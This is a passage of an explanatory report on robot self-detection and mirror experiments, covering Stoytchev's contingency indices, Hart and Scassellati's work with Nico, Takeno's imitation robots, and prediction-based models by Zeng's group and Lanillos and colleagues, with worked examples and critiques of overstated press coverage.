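Stoytchev's program kept totals for each marker, so a marker labelled "self" kept that label while the robot was still. Nico's arm also kept its label when still in the later Yale program, but that program had to start again whenever it lost track of the arm. Stoytchev's markers had unique colours, so his program could recognise a marker that had gone out of sight and still have its totals.

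A long record makes the indices slow to change. Stoytchev hoped that self-detection would help robots built from many identical modules detect when one had come loose. But if a marker moved on cue after all 500 commands and then fell off the arm, its sufficiency would drop below 0.75 only after another 167 commands, or about a quarter of an hour. Stoytchev noticed that the indices hardly changed after the first five minutes, and suggested calculating them over a recent period instead, which would shorten the wait.

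The record also depends on the markers, which gave the program a ready-made list of things to classify. Stoytchev acknowledged this and proposed that future robots learn their own visual features. *Yielding Self-Perception in Robots Through Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2017) described a method of self-detection that does not need to track body parts.

He wrote that his paper dealt only with self-detection, not self-recognition. He thought it plausible that self-recognition in children begins with self-detection, but premature to say that his program explained how any animal does it.

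### Whether the indices capture causation

Stoytchev argued that a robot detects itself by finding out what its commands cause, and that earlier programs had found only probabilities. He cited Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causation, and held that the only way to know whether one thing caused another is to consider whether the first was necessary for the second and whether it was sufficient.

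This argument has a problem when a third event causes both signals. Suppose a timer in the laboratory triggers a command to the arm and, one second later, jerks a toy on the table. After ten ticks, the arm has received ten commands and the toy has moved ten times, each time within the time window. Both indices equal 1, so the program labels the toy "self", although the toy would have moved even if the timer had sent the arm no commands.

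The indices cannot detect this because they are probabilities. As Stoytchev said in a footnote, one estimates the chance of a movement given a command, and the other the chance of a command given a movement. Watson also treated them as a form of conditional probability, and suggested that people learn to reason by logical implication only later. Pearl's versions of necessity and sufficiency differ because they concern what would have happened without the supposed cause. The Yale program used the chance of movement with the motors on and the chance with them off. Those two numbers, together with how often the motors run, are enough to calculate a version of Stoytchev's two indices.

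Stoytchev's robot had good evidence of causation because its program chose each movement at random. An outside event was therefore unlikely to be driving both the commands and the markers. Drug trials assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason. Nico also moved at random, so it had the same advantage. A robot would lose this advantage once it began responding to its surroundings, for example if a doorbell made both the robot and a person nearby turn round.

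Causation is also too broad a test for finding one's own body. The arm's commands caused the picture on the television to move, but they would cause a human mimic to move too. The program would classify the picture, but not a slow mimic, as the robot's own body only because the picture had no noticeable lag.

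## Nico locates its arm through a mirror (Yale, 2012)

Gold and Scassellati's programs could label a moving arm in a mirror as "self" but could not work out where the arm was. Justin Hart, a later doctoral student of Scassellati's, took up that problem with the same robot. *Mirror Perspective-Taking with a Humanoid Robot* (Hart and Scassellati, 2012) describes a program that uses a reflection to calculate the position of Nico's hand in space. The program works from where the hand appears in each of several poses, so it does not use the motor-to-vision delay, unlike methods based on when something in the image moves.

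### Learning the arm and the cameras together

Nico first had to learn its arm's structure, how the arm moved through space and how those movements looked to its cameras. It learned this by watching the arm move, Hart explained in Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror*. It could then predict where its hand would appear after a movement, both in three dimensions and in each camera's image.

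A simple arm that moves in a flat plane illustrates what such a model contains. If its two segments have lengths a and b, the shoulder is at angle α and the elbow bends by a further angle β, then the hand is at

x = a cos α + b cos(α + β), y = a sin α + b sin(α + β).

Sensors in the joints supply the angles. The robot can learn the lengths by moving to many positions and choosing the values that make its predictions best match what it sees. A real arm has more joints, and the robot must also learn where its cameras are and how each one maps points in space to points in an image.

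Engineers usually build these values into a robot or measure them before putting it to work. Scassellati told the Yale Daily News that even robots from the same assembly line differ slightly and wear down differently, so a robot that could update its own model might last longer. Hart had already shown that Nico could adjust its model to use a tool.

### The mirror as a second camera

Two quantities describe the position of a flat mirror. Let n be an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the glass, and let d be the distance from the robot's camera to the plane of the glass, measured along n. A point p then appears in the mirror at

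p′ = p − 2(n·p − d)n.

Here n·p is how far p lies from the camera in the direction of n, so n·p − d is p's distance from the mirror, negative on the robot's side. The reflection of p is twice that distance from p, straight through the mirror.

Suppose that the camera is at (0, 0, 0) and that the three coordinates give centimetres to the right, up and forward. The mirror stands at an angle to the robot, with n = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and d = 100, and Nico's hand is at p = (10, −20, 55). Then

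n·p = 0.6 × 10 + 0 × (−20) + 0.8 × 55 = 50,

n·p − d = −50,

p′ = (10, −20, 55) + 100 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (70, −20, 135).

The hand is 50 cm in front of the glass, and its reflection appears 50 cm behind the glass. A robot that treated the reflection as a real object would locate its hand one metre from where it really is. Given n and d, the robot can apply the same formula to the reflection to recover the hand's true position.

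Hart and Scassellati had the robot treat the mirror as a camera in a new position. In the example, the formula places this virtual camera at (120, 0, 160), behind the glass. A camera there, facing the room, would see the hand as the real camera sees it in the mirror, but with left and right swapped. The virtual camera is about 153 cm from the real hand, the same distance as the real camera is from the hand's reflection. Once the robot knows where the virtual camera is, it can interpret a reflection as an ordinary view from that position.

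Nico had to find the virtual camera for itself. It observed its hand in the mirror in several poses, while its arm model supplied the hand's real position in each. The program then looked for a single viewpoint consistent with all the observations. Finding that viewpoint also locates the mirror, which lies halfway between the real and virtual cameras.

With perfect measurements, one pose would be enough to locate the mirror, because the mirror crosses the line between the hand and its reflection at the midpoint and at right angles. But if the robot's estimate of the mirror's angle is wrong by one degree, the reflected line of sight turns by two degrees, and the estimated position of a hand half a metre from the glass is off by about 17 mm. Using several poses helps to average out such errors.

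### Three centimetres of error

Hart and Scassellati compared the hand position that the arm model predicted with the position that Nico's two cameras measured.

| Mean difference between prediction and measurement | Hand seen directly | Hand seen in the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Position in space | 5.12 mm | 31.55 mm |
| Position in the camera image | 5.66 pixels | 18.47 pixels |

The error in space was about six times as large through the mirror. Some increase was to be expected, because the reflection is farther away than the hand, and two cameras measure depth less accurately at a distance. Any error in estimating the mirror's position adds to the total.

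These figures measure how well two of the robot's own estimates agree. An error common to both, such as a model in which every length was 5% too long, would not show up in them. An independent measurement of the hand's position would have been a stronger test.

New Scientist's *Robot learns to recognise itself in the mirror* (2012) gave the accuracy as "2 centimetres in any dimension" and called it a feat no robot had managed before. Gizmodo's *No, we didn't just create a self-aware robot* cited the same two centimetres as evidence that Nico did the task "very poorly". The figure probably came from the 31.55 mm error, which is about 18 mm in each dimension if spread evenly over three. A 31.55 mm error is easily small enough to place the hand on the correct side of the mirror, but it would be a problem in a mark test, where three centimetres could be the distance from an eyebrow to a cheek.

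Hart and Scassellati believed their robotic system was the first to try using a mirror in this way. *The narcissistic robot* (2010) had already described how to calibrate a robot arm by observing it in a mirror through a camera mounted on its hand. Hart and Scassellati's claim therefore holds only for using a learned body model to work out a mirror's viewpoint.

### What Hart supplied

The most important help was a visual marker on Nico's hand, which the vision program tracked. This meant the robot did not have to find its hand among other objects, or work out that the hand in the mirror and the hand in front of it were the same. The program was also designed to treat the image as a reflection, so it calculated the mirror's position without checking whether there was a mirror. Hoffmann and colleagues described Hart's work as using advanced computer vision, kinematics and epipolar geometry,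 which relates two views of the same scene. They considered most research on robot self-recognition up to 2020 to be largely engineered.

Nico therefore never had to distinguish its own hand from someone else's, and Hart and Scassellati evaluated the program only on how accurately it located the hand. The method could perhaps have been adapted to make that distinction. If the marker had been on a visitor's hand, the program would probably have found no single viewpoint that fitted all the poses, and the poor fit would suggest that the hand was not the robot's own. This would be a stricter test than timing, because a mimic would have to copy the hand's position as well as the moment it moved.

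They also measured accuracy only for the hand, although the system was meant to locate objects in general. Nanowerk's *Using robots to study self-awareness* (2012) reported that Nico could use a mirror to determine where objects were, but BBC News' *Robot learns to recognise itself in mirror* described this only as the ultimate aim, and compared it to a driver's use of a rear-view mirror. Extending the method to other objects is plausible, but the robot would have to find each one in the image without a marker.

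Hart pointed out that a robot that reached naively for a reflection would hit the glass. Robots still make this kind of mistake. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent robot-control systems on eight object-handling tasks in a simulated workspace, with and without mirrors. Without mirrors, the systems succeeded in 61% to 73% of attempts. With mirrors, their success rates fell by between 10.8 percentage points, for a system that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 56.7 points, averaged over three mirror arrangements.

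Some of the robots appeared to reach for reflected objects, and others misjudged where the real ones were. Liu and colleagues also tested two of the systems with plain panels in place of the mirrors, to check whether the robots were failing just because they bumped into things. At least half of the failures that occurred only with a mirror involved no contact with the mirror or the panel. The comparison with Nico is loose, because these systems had to handle a wide range of tasks and had no marker to follow. Still, it suggests that general skill at handling objects doesn't automatically include the geometry that Hart built into his program.

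### A test "in the coming months"

Hart wanted Nico to take the mark test next, and told BBC News in August 2012, "I'm trying to pass the full mirror test." BBC News reported that Nico would take the test in the coming months and that Hart would publish his findings in the spring. The science news site Phys.org also reported that the Yale researchers were trying to program a robot that could pass (*Robot NICO learning self awareness using mirrors*, 2012).

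Hart told the Yale Daily News that Nico would learn a three-dimensional model of its body, including its colours. Hart would then change something about the robot's appearance, and Nico would look in a mirror and identify what was different. As the newspaper described it, the planned test did not require Nico to touch the changed spot, so it was easier than the one Gallup gave to chimpanzees.

Hart and Scassellati called the ability to interpret reflections "an important capability required in order to pass the Mirror Test". A robot built like Nico may need this ability, but Hoffmann and colleagues doubt that infants or animals locate the mark by geometry, and the Nao robot that they later gave a mark test did not use geometry.

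Several news reports overstated the work. BBC News and New Scientist ran headlines announcing that a robot "learns to recognise itself", although the BBC article said only that Nico "could soon pass" the mirror test. Physics Today (2012) summarised the BBC article under the headline "Student developing first self-aware robot", and wrote that Nico could recognise its arm from appearance alone. Hart had told BBC News that his approach was based on "appearance rather than motion", but his published program found the hand by its marker. Science Illustrated reported that Nico had passed the mirror test, though the same article quoted Hart explaining that his experiment differed from Gallup's.

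Hart used the term "self-awareness" in a much weaker sense than most readers would expect. The summary of his 2013 talk *The Self-Awareness of Robots* defines the field as building "machines which learn about their hardware and sensors through data sampled during operation". By that definition, a robot that calibrates its own arm has some self-awareness, even if it can't think about itself. Hart told the Yale Daily News that a self-aware robot was not a thinking or feeling one.

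### Objections from Goswami and Gizmodo

Ambarish Goswami, a principal scientist at the Honda Research Institute in California, told the Yale Daily News that a robot could never be self-aware in the way an animal can. He called the limited self-awareness that Hart planned to test "purely an image-processing program". He gave the example of a robot that stops at the top of a staircase because its program responds to a sensor reading, without any fear of falling.

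Goswami's description fits the planned test fairly well, since comparing a learned appearance with a new image is image processing. It fits the 2012 system less well, because that system also used a model of the arm to relate images to the robot's own joints. But the system was still calculating positions, which gives no reason to believe that Nico thought about itself.

His claim about what robots could never do needs a separate argument. The staircase example shows that a machine can behave cautiously without feeling fear, but not that every possible machine must lack such feelings.

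Gizmodo objected mainly to the press coverage, and singled out the technology site KurzweilAI for reporting that Nico had achieved self-awareness. It correctly noted that Nico had only located its arm and had not passed the mark test. Gizmodo also argued that self-awareness requires introspection and involves several regions of the human brain, and advised scepticism until engineers built something equivalent. The point about brain regions is less persuasive, because the way humans achieve self-awareness doesn't settle whether a machine could achieve it differently.

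### No report that Nico took the test

There appears to be no published report of Nico taking the mark test. BBC News expected Hart's findings in spring 2013, but *Justin W. Hart*, an online bibliography of his work, lists nothing between the 2012 conference paper and 2017. In his 2013 talk, Hart described a robot that looks in a mirror and locates a reference point on itself, which matches the experiment he had already published.

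Hart received his doctorate in November 2014 for a dissertation called "Robot Self-Modeling", according to the profile that accompanies his talk *Human Interaction with Robots*. That profile and Hart's own summary, in *Justin Hart*, both describe a robot that learned about its body and senses from its own data, but neither mentions a mark test. The selected publications on the University of Texas at Austin's page *Justin Hart* include a 2017 journal article with the same title as the dissertation, but no title that refers to a mark test. Hoffmann and colleagues covered Hart's work in their 2020 review of robots and mirrors and also reported no mark test by him.

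Hart may have tried the test without publicising the result, since short summaries leave things out. Nico is unlikely to have passed, however. Nanowerk reported in August 2012 that no robot had yet done so, and Hart had told journalists he was working towards it, so he would have had good reason to announce a success.

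## Takeno's imitating robots and the claim of machine consciousness

Junichi Takeno, a roboticist at Meiji University in Japan, claimed much more for his robots than the Yale group or Stoytchev did for theirs. In 2004 he had small wheeled robots imitate their own reflections, and he took the results as evidence that the robots were conscious. In *A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition* (2008), he wrote that his robot had solved the mystery of people's ability to recognise themselves in a mirror.

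Takeno regarded the Yale work as engineering. He argued that a program like Nico's might pick out a reflection but could explain nothing about human consciousness, because its designers had not tried to build a conscious system. Takeno did try to build one, starting from his own theory of consciousness, so his claim of machine consciousness depends on whether that theory is right.

### Consciousness as consistency

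Takeno defined consciousness as "consistency of cognition and behavior". He used "cognition" to mean understanding what is going on, including what someone else is doing. On this view, a conscious system keeps its understanding of an action consistent with its own performance of that action.

Takeno and his colleague Keita Inaba set out the reasoning in a paper they first presented in 2003, *Consistency between Cognition and Behavior Creates Consciousness*. They started from mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. They also relied on the psychologist Merlin Donald's theory that human intelligence developed through imitation long before language. An imitator has to turn an action it perceives into an action of its own. Inaba and Takeno concluded that human self-consciousness grew out of learning by imitation, and they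 defined consciousness as the process that makes such learning possible.

That last step is weak. Imitation may well have helped consciousness evolve, but that wouldn't make them the same process. For example, speech could not have evolved without breathing, but the two are different processes.

Suzuki, Inaba and Takeno wrote in *Conscious Robot That Distinguishes Between Self and Others and Implements Imitation Behavior* (2005) that the definition explains almost all conscious behaviour in humans. A person who lies still and remembers a tune seems to be a counterexample, since the cognition has no behaviour to be consistent with. Takeno avoided such cases by treating thinking as a kind of behaviour, which makes the definition harder to refute but also less informative. Inaba and Takeno treated phenomenal consciousness similarly, proposing that the felt quality of seeing red is itself a behaviour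 or the memory of one, but they did not explain why such a behaviour should feel like anything.

Inaba and Takeno also applied the theory to mirrors. They conjectured that we take what we perceive for someone else's action when it differs a lot from what we are doing, and for our own when the difference is small. They had not yet put a robot in front of a mirror. The experiments in that paper only tested whether an artificial neural network learned simple logic operations as quickly when they joined its cognition and behaviour halves. It generally did, which was useful to know before building the robot but has no bearing on whether the network was conscious.

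### Perceiving and acting with the same neurons

Takeno called his network the Module of Nerves for Advanced Dynamics, or MoNAD. It is a recurrent network, meaning that some of its output returns as input at the next step. Komatsu and Takeno, in *Research and Development of Conscious Robot* (2010), described how it works:

1. The module receives three inputs: readings from the robot's sensors, feedback about the robot's own latest movement, and its own interpretation of the situation from one step earlier.
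2. A cognition part uses these inputs to work out what is happening now, while a behaviour part works out what to do.
3. Both parts share a central layer of artificial neurons. The same neurons therefore carry information about actions the robot perceives and actions it performs, much as mirror neurons do.
4. A further layer holds a label for what the module currently perceives, such as "moving forward". The module copies this label into a matching slot for behaviour, where it influences the next step unless another module overrides it.
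5. The module sends a command to the motors and feeds a record of that command back to its own input.

Takeno's group trained each module in advance by giving it the correct outputs, so the robot did not discover imitation on its own.

The first experiments used the Khepera II, a small commercial robot with infrared sensors, and combined three modules. One imitated whatever the robot sensed in front of it, and another made the robot back away when it was too close and advance when it was too far. The third, which Takeno called the settlement module, coordinated the other two. The distance module was probably essential in front of a mirror, because a robot that only imitated its reflection would keep doing whatever it was already doing.

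Coloured lights on the robot showed what the network was representing. According to Staedter's Discovery News article *Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness* (2005), two red lights stood for the robot's own behaviour and two green ones for the other's. A blue light flashed when the robot was both recognising a behaviour and imitating it. For example, it came on if the reflection moved forward and the robot represented both the reflection and itself as moving forward.

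The program used these matches to calculate a coincidence rate, the share of comparisons in which the robot's own behaviour matched the behaviour it perceived. A robot that can only advance, stop or back up will sometimes match its partner by chance. If all three behaviours were equally common, two robots acting independently would match about a third of the time, so a rate of 33% would indicate no imitation.

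### A mirror, a puppet and a twin

Takeno ran three main experiments with the Khepera II robots. In the first, the robot faced a mirror that reflected 98% of infrared light, compared with about 85% for an ordinary mirror. In the second, it faced another robot of the same type, which it controlled through cables. The second robot had only a simple program for carrying out those commands. In the third, Takeno removed the cables and gave the second robot the same imitation system as the first, so that each imitated the other.

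In 2010 Komatsu and Takeno repeated these experiments with e-pucks, another type of small wheeled robot, and added a version in which they delayed the signals to the puppet.

| What the robot faced | Coincidence rate, Khepera II | Coincidence rate, e-puck |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reflection | about 70% | about 95% |
| A robot it controlled by cable | about 60% | about 76% |
| A robot it controlled by cable, with an added delay | not reported | about 36% |
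| An identical robot imitating it back | about 50% | about 49% |

Takeno set the Khepera II to classify what it faced as "self" if the coincidence rate was 60% or higher. Under this rule, the robot classified its reflection as "self" and the independent twin as "other."

The threshold was also the puppet's approximate score, because Takeno considered the puppet part of the first robot's body. It obeyed that robot's commands as a hand obeys a person, so he reasoned that anything that matched the robot at least as well as the puppet did should count as self. But the puppet is a body part only because Takeno decided it was, and a threshold taken from these results was bound to sort them this way. Takeno reported that the three rates varied over time without crossing. He gave only approximate rates and no number of runs, so it is hard to judge how reliably the threshold would sort new trials.

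In an earlier paper on the Khepera II work, *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot* (2005), Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki also included a robot that moved at random. They wanted to rule out the possibility that the "reflection" was another robot copying on purpose or making the same movements by chance. These are sensible controls, and the random robot would have shown how much agreement came from chance, but the 2008 paper gives no rate for the random robot.

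The e-puck system had six modules instead of three. One represented "pain" when the robot hit the mirror, one represented "solitude" when it lost sight of its reflection, and two represented "pleasant" and "unpleasant" feelings, which depended partly on whether the imitation was succeeding. Komatsu and Takeno thought these feelings helped the robot avoid disturbances and so raised its score at the mirror. They may be right, but they had changed the robot as well as the program, and the score against an independent twin did not rise.

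The puppet's results are less consistent than the averages suggest. Komatsu and Takeno reported that the undelayed puppet scored higher than the reflection for a while, until the two robots' movements went out of sync. The delayed puppet scored lower than the independent twin. By Takeno's measure, a part of the robot's own "body" was therefore less "self" than a separate robot making its own decisions. The programs used by Nico and Stoytchev would have handled a steady delay better, because they learned how long the robots' movements took to appear.

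### From 70% to 100% to 95%

Staedter reported in December 2005 that "70 percent of the time, the robot understood that the mirror image was itself", and that Takeno hoped to reach 100% within a year. The 70% was the coincidence rate, which measured how often two movements matched. It was not the share of trials in which the robot recognised itself, although Staedter's wording suggests that. With a threshold of 60%, a robot that scored 70% in every trial would recognise its reflection every time.

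Takeno's "100%" came from a different measure, not from an improved robot. The 2008 paper describes the experiments he dated to 1 September 2004, and the coincidence rate in front of the mirror was still about 70%. Takeno acknowledged that this rate had not reached 100%. He based his claim of complete success on the fact that the reflection always scored higher than the puppet, so the robot always judged the reflection to be at least as close to itself as a part of its own body.

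This paper first appeared in the December 2008 issue of the *International Journal on Smart Sensing and Intelligent Systems*. Takeno wrote in it that three years had passed since the Discovery News article, which fits that date. The journal's current page for the paper gives the same page numbers but a publication date of 2 November 2017, which is probably when a publisher put the journal's old issues online. A reader who relied on the 2017 date might think that Takeno's robots had improved from 95% in 2010 to 100% in 2017.

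The 95% in 2010 was again a coincidence rate, so it should be compared with the original 70%. Komatsu and Takeno encouraged the confusion by writing that their robot "cognizes mirror images with a high success rate of 95%". Lytle went further in *Self-aware robot may help restore lost limbs*, an undated news report for the technology site TechRadar, writing that a Meiji robot could recognise itself "almost 100 per cent of the time".

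The early press account also conflicts with Takeno's paper. Staedter wrote that the blue lights, which marked successful imitation, flashed less often in front of the mirror than in the other experiments. In Takeno's figures, imitation succeeded most often in front of the mirror. Staedter may have misunderstood a demonstration, or the lights may have followed a different rule at that point. The conflict matters because Takeno's whole argument depends on the mirror ranking highest.

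### A press story that the builder endorsed

In its headline, Discovery News said that a robot "demonstrates self awareness". The blog Boing Boing, in *selfaware robot* (2005), more cautiously called the work "arguably a step toward self-awareness". Takeno counted more than 26,000 websites that picked up the story within a couple of weeks.

Reporters had claimed more for Nico than its builders did, but Takeno mostly agreed with the headlines about his robot. In *The Self-Aware Robot*, an August 2006 reply to his critics, he called his machine "the world's first successful result of mirror image cognition". He told Staedter that, for humans, being conscious essentially means understanding their own behaviour and other people's. Komatsu and Takeno wrote in 2010 that their results made them believe their system could achieve self-consciousness.

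None of these robots took the mark test, although Takeno cited Gallup's work and treated his own experiments as an answer to the same question. In a chapter of his 2012 book, *New Architecture of Robot Consciousness and the Robot Mind*, he wrote that the robot had passed "our mirror image cognition tests" for the first time in the world. Takeno's group had designed both the tests and the standard for passing them.

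### Arrabales's narrower reading

Raúl Arrabales Moreno, who writes about machine consciousness, discussed the 2005 experiments in a blog post, *Can a robot pass the mirror test?* He accepted that the robots were "in some way" passing a mirror test, with what he called 70% accuracy. But he was reluctant to call them self-conscious and preferred to say they had "a-consciousness" of the image they recognised.

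The term is short for access consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished from phenomenal consciousness. A system has access consciousness of information if it can use it freely, for example to reason and to control its actions. A robot could have access to the fact that an image matches its own movements without thinking about itself, and without the match feeling like anything.

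Arrabales's reading is more plausible than Takeno's, but it may still be generous. The Khepera II used information about how the image was moving, because it needed this to imitate the image. But Takeno does not describe the robot using the judgement that the image was "self". The program compared the coincidence rate with a threshold and recorded it, and the robot carried on imitating. The case for the e-puck is slightly stronger, because successful imitation affected its "pleasant" and "unpleasant" modules, which influenced how it moved. But the e-puck was using the quality of the match, and did not need to judge that the image was its own.

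### Why a reflection wins

A more basic objection is that the mirror's high score follows from how Takeno defined the test. The robot treats whatever best matches its behaviour as "self". A reflection moves at the same instant as the robot, so it was almost certain to score highest.

Suppose that a robot changes its behaviour every ten steps, and that its partner copies each change three steps late. They disagree for three steps and then agree for seven, which gives a coincidence rate of 70%. In general, if each behaviour lasts L steps and the copy lags by d steps, the rate is

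(L − d) / L.

With L = 10, a lag of four steps gives 60% and a lag of five gives 50%. These lags were chosen to reproduce the Khepera II results, and the real robots were certainly noisier, but the order of the lags is realistic. The only delay at the mirror is the time the robot takes to sense and interpret the image. A puppet also has to receive its command and start its motors. An independent twin has to sense the first robot, choose a response and move. Delay alone could therefore explain Takeno's ranking without a theory of consciousness.

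The e-puck experiment supports this explanation. When Komatsu and Takeno delayed the puppet's signals and kept everything else the same, its rate fell from about 76% to about 36%, close to what chance would produce if all three behaviours were equally common. They acknowledged that the delay was an important factor in how the robot distinguished itself from others and needed further study.

A commenter under shinyplasticbag's Slashdot post *Robot Demonstrates Self-awareness* (2005) had made a related point on the day of the Discovery News article. The commenter wrote that the experiment "merely demonstrates that the robot can detect which of two images its movements affect", and that a robot controlling a traffic light would not thereby have a sense of self that included the light. Takeno counted the puppet, which is very like that traffic light, as part of the robot's self.

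### How far Takeno answered his critics

In his 2006 reply, Takeno promised to present the main opinions on both sides and to answer the questions people had raised. He began by restating his definition of consciousness, which clarifies what he meant by a conscious robot. But restating it cannot persuade people who doubt the definition, and they include most of those who doubt that a coincidence rate amounts to self-awareness.

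In his 2008 paper, Takeno reconsidered the experiments in light of comments he had received and attributed the ranking to "complexity". Only imperfections in the mirror and interference with the infrared sensor affect a reflection. A puppet has its own friction with the floor, slightly different motors and sensors, and its own program. An independent twin has all of these differences, and its program is more complicated. Takeno thought each addition reduced the agreement between the two robots.

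Friction and mismatched motors probably did reduce the scores. But this explanation still supports the objection's main point, that the reflection scored highest because it was the most exact copy available. Takeno accepted that no conceivable robot could outperform a robot's own mirror image. He then asked whether his robot could tell itself apart from any other robot, and answered, "No, it can't." He wrote that if another robot had better sensors and moved better, his robot would take it for a part of itself.

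Takeno saw this as a strength of the theory. He suggested that it explained why an amputee might come to feel that a good artificial limb is part of the body, and why a mirror that makes a missing arm appear present can relieve phantom pain. People's sense of their own bodies may well depend partly on close matching of this kind. If so, the coincidence rate would be a reasonable model of one ingredient of body ownership, and the robots' results are compatible with that. But the results do not independently support the claim that matching produces consciousness, because Takeno assumed that claim when he designed the network.

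The experiments could still have failed, because the network might have imitated too poorly for the three rates to differ clearly. Building one that worked on a small robot with noisy sensors took some skill. But a failure would have counted against the network or the sensors, and Takeno could have kept his definition of consciousness unchanged.

Takeno later described the result more modestly. In *The world has started paying attention to robots with human consciousness*, an article Meiji University published in 2018, he wrote that a robot takes its mirror image for another because the image is not connected to its body, and that it "will never change this perception". His program marked the image as "something special" because the robot could not tell the image's movements from its own. He had already called the reflection a special "other" in the 2008 paper that announced 100% success.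 On this account, the robot did not recognise itself in the mirror as most readers would understand the phrase, because it never took the reflection to be itself.

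## Robots that predict their own movements in a mirror

Takeno's robots compared their own behaviour with an image's in three broad categories: advancing, stopping and backing up. Two later groups made the comparison more exact. Their robots learned to predict how their own movements would look, then checked the camera image against that prediction. Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing built its predictor from simulated brain cells. Lanillos and colleagues based theirs on active inference, a theory of how the brain perceives and acts.

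Prediction should help most when several arms move at once. If three robots start waving at the same moment, the delay between a robot's motor command and the movement it sees fits all three reflections equally well. A robot that predicts the angle its arm will reach can reject the two reflections that swing elsewhere.

### Learning from the order of spikes

In *Towards Robot Self-consciousness (I)* (2016), Zeng, Zhao and Bai applied a model of the brain's mirror neuron system to robots facing a mirror. In *Toward Robot Self-Consciousness (II)* (2018), they and their colleagues extended the model and tested it on three identical-looking robots.

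The model uses spiking neurons, artificial cells that add up incoming signals and send out a brief pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. A rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity changes the strength of each connection according to which cell fired first. The connection grows stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fires just after. *BrainCog* (2022), a paper on the group's software for simulating brains, gives the change for one pair of spikes as

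W(Δt) = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0,

W(Δt) = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0.

Here Δt is the time from the sending cell's spike to the receiving cell's. The two A values set the largest possible change, and the two τ values set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move apart. If both A values are 1 and both τ values are 20 milliseconds, the connection strengthens by 0.61 when the receiving cell fires 10 milliseconds after the sending cell, and by 0.14 when it fires 40 milliseconds after. The connection weakens by 0.61 when the receiving cell fires 10 milliseconds before the sending cell.

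In Zeng's model, motor cells represent the angle of the robot's own arm movement, and visual cells represent the angles of the movements its camera detects. Each arm movement strengthens the connections from the active motor cells to the visual cells that fire shortly afterwards. The other robots' reflections also activate visual cells, so the robot at first learns wrong connections along with the right one.

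Repetition lets a robot distinguish its own reflection from other robots. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, one robot kept making the same 88° movement while the other two made 100 random movements each. Spread evenly over 360 degrees, those 200 movements would produce any particular wrong angle less than once on average, whereas the robot's own reflection would show roughly 88° every time. The strongest connection from the motor cells for 88° led to the visual cells for 88°, so the robot then predicted that it would see an 88° movement whenever it made one.

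### Three identical robots at one mirror

In the test, the three robots moved their arms at random in front of the mirror at the same time, and each had to pick out its own reflection. The program counted an observed movement as a match if it came within 4° of the predicted angle and within two seconds. Zeng and colleagues chose 4° because the angles the camera detected typically differed from the expected ones by 3.69°. Each cycle of movement had 20 points, which gave 19 steps to compare.

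The robot must have told its own movements from another robot's almost entirely by their angle. The two-second tolerance is about four times as wide as Stoytchev's window, and robots that move simultaneously will often fall inside it. If the arms' movements were spread evenly over the full circle, another robot's movement would match the angle by chance only about once in 40 steps, or about once every two cycles. Even if the movements covered only 90 degrees, about two out of 19 would match by chance.

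Each robot identified its own reflection in all nine tests. A robot that guessed would do this about once in 20,000 attempts, so the method clearly works on robots that move at random. But none of the three tried to copy another. Zeng and colleagues wrote that the robots passed "the mirror test", but nobody had marked the robots, so this report calls it a mirror task.

The robots also learned what their bodies looked like, using an image-recognition network trained on 1,000 pictures of each of four classes, including "left arm" and "head of others". The network helped them find body parts in the image, but not tell identical robots apart.

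Zeng's group named one stage of their model after the insula, a brain region that becomes active when people recognise themselves. The resemblance is loose, since this stage compares the prediction with the image only by checking whether two angles agree. The title of their 2018 paper implies a stronger claim than its abstract, where they said only that the model was a feasible "foundation for robot self recognition".

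The group also released code for a simulated version of the test. According to BrainCog's *Mirror Test*, the simulated arms move without error, so the code sets the angle tolerance to zero. Running it therefore checks the logic of the method, but testing how well the method handles noise would require real arms.

Members of the group later applied similar ideas to touch. Zhao, Lu and Zeng (2023), in *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model that replicates the rubber hand illusion*, modelled the illusion in which people come to feel that a rubber hand is their own, usually because someone strokes it in time with their hidden real hand. The illusion suggests that people's sense of their own bodies also depends partly on matching signals, and that a close enough match can mislead them too.

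### Active inference

Active inference assumes that the brain never observes the body or the world directly and must infer the causes of its sensory signals from those signals alone. According to the theory, the brain has a generative model, which predicts the signals it should receive if its current estimate of the situation is right. When the actual signals differ from the prediction, the brain can reduce the error by changing its estimate, which is perception, or by moving the body so that the signals match the prediction, which is action.

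Both processes reduce a quantity called free energy. It is an upper bound on "surprise", which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the sensor readings. Under the simplifying assumptions that Lanillos and colleagues used, reducing free energy means reducing squared prediction errors, with less weight on errors from noisier sensors.

They applied the theory to TIAGo, a wheeled robot with a camera in its head and an arm with seven joints. For a single joint, write μ for the robot's estimate of the joint's angle, sₚ for the angle the joint sensor reports, and sᵥ for the hand's position in the camera image. The learned model g(μ) predicts where the hand should appear. Leaving out the goal for a moment, the estimate changes at the rate

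(sₚ − μ)/Σₚ + g′(μ) × (sᵥ − g(μ))/Σᵥ.

The two bracketed differences are the prediction errors of the joint sensor and the camera. Σₚ and Σᵥ are the variances assumed for each sensor, so a noisy sensor has less influence. The slope g′(μ) is the number of pixels the hand should shift for each degree the joint turns. The program uses it to convert an error in the image into a correction to the angle.

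Suppose that the hand shifts two pixels per degree, so that g(μ) = 2μ. The robot estimates the angle at 30° and expects the hand at pixel 60, but the joint sensor reports 32° and the camera finds the hand at pixel 66. With variances of 1 and 4, the rate of change is

2/1 + 2 × 6/4 = 5.

The estimate therefore rises and, if the arm stays still, settles at 32.5°, between the joint sensor's reading of 32° and the 33° inferred from the camera.

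The program changes the arm's speed by the same amount with the opposite sign, which pushes the arm back towards its estimated position. This becomes useful once there is a goal. The program then adds a third term that pulls the estimate towards an arm position with the hand at, say, the left of the image. The joint sensor's reading now differs from the estimate, and the robot removes the difference by moving its arm to the left.

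### What the networks learned

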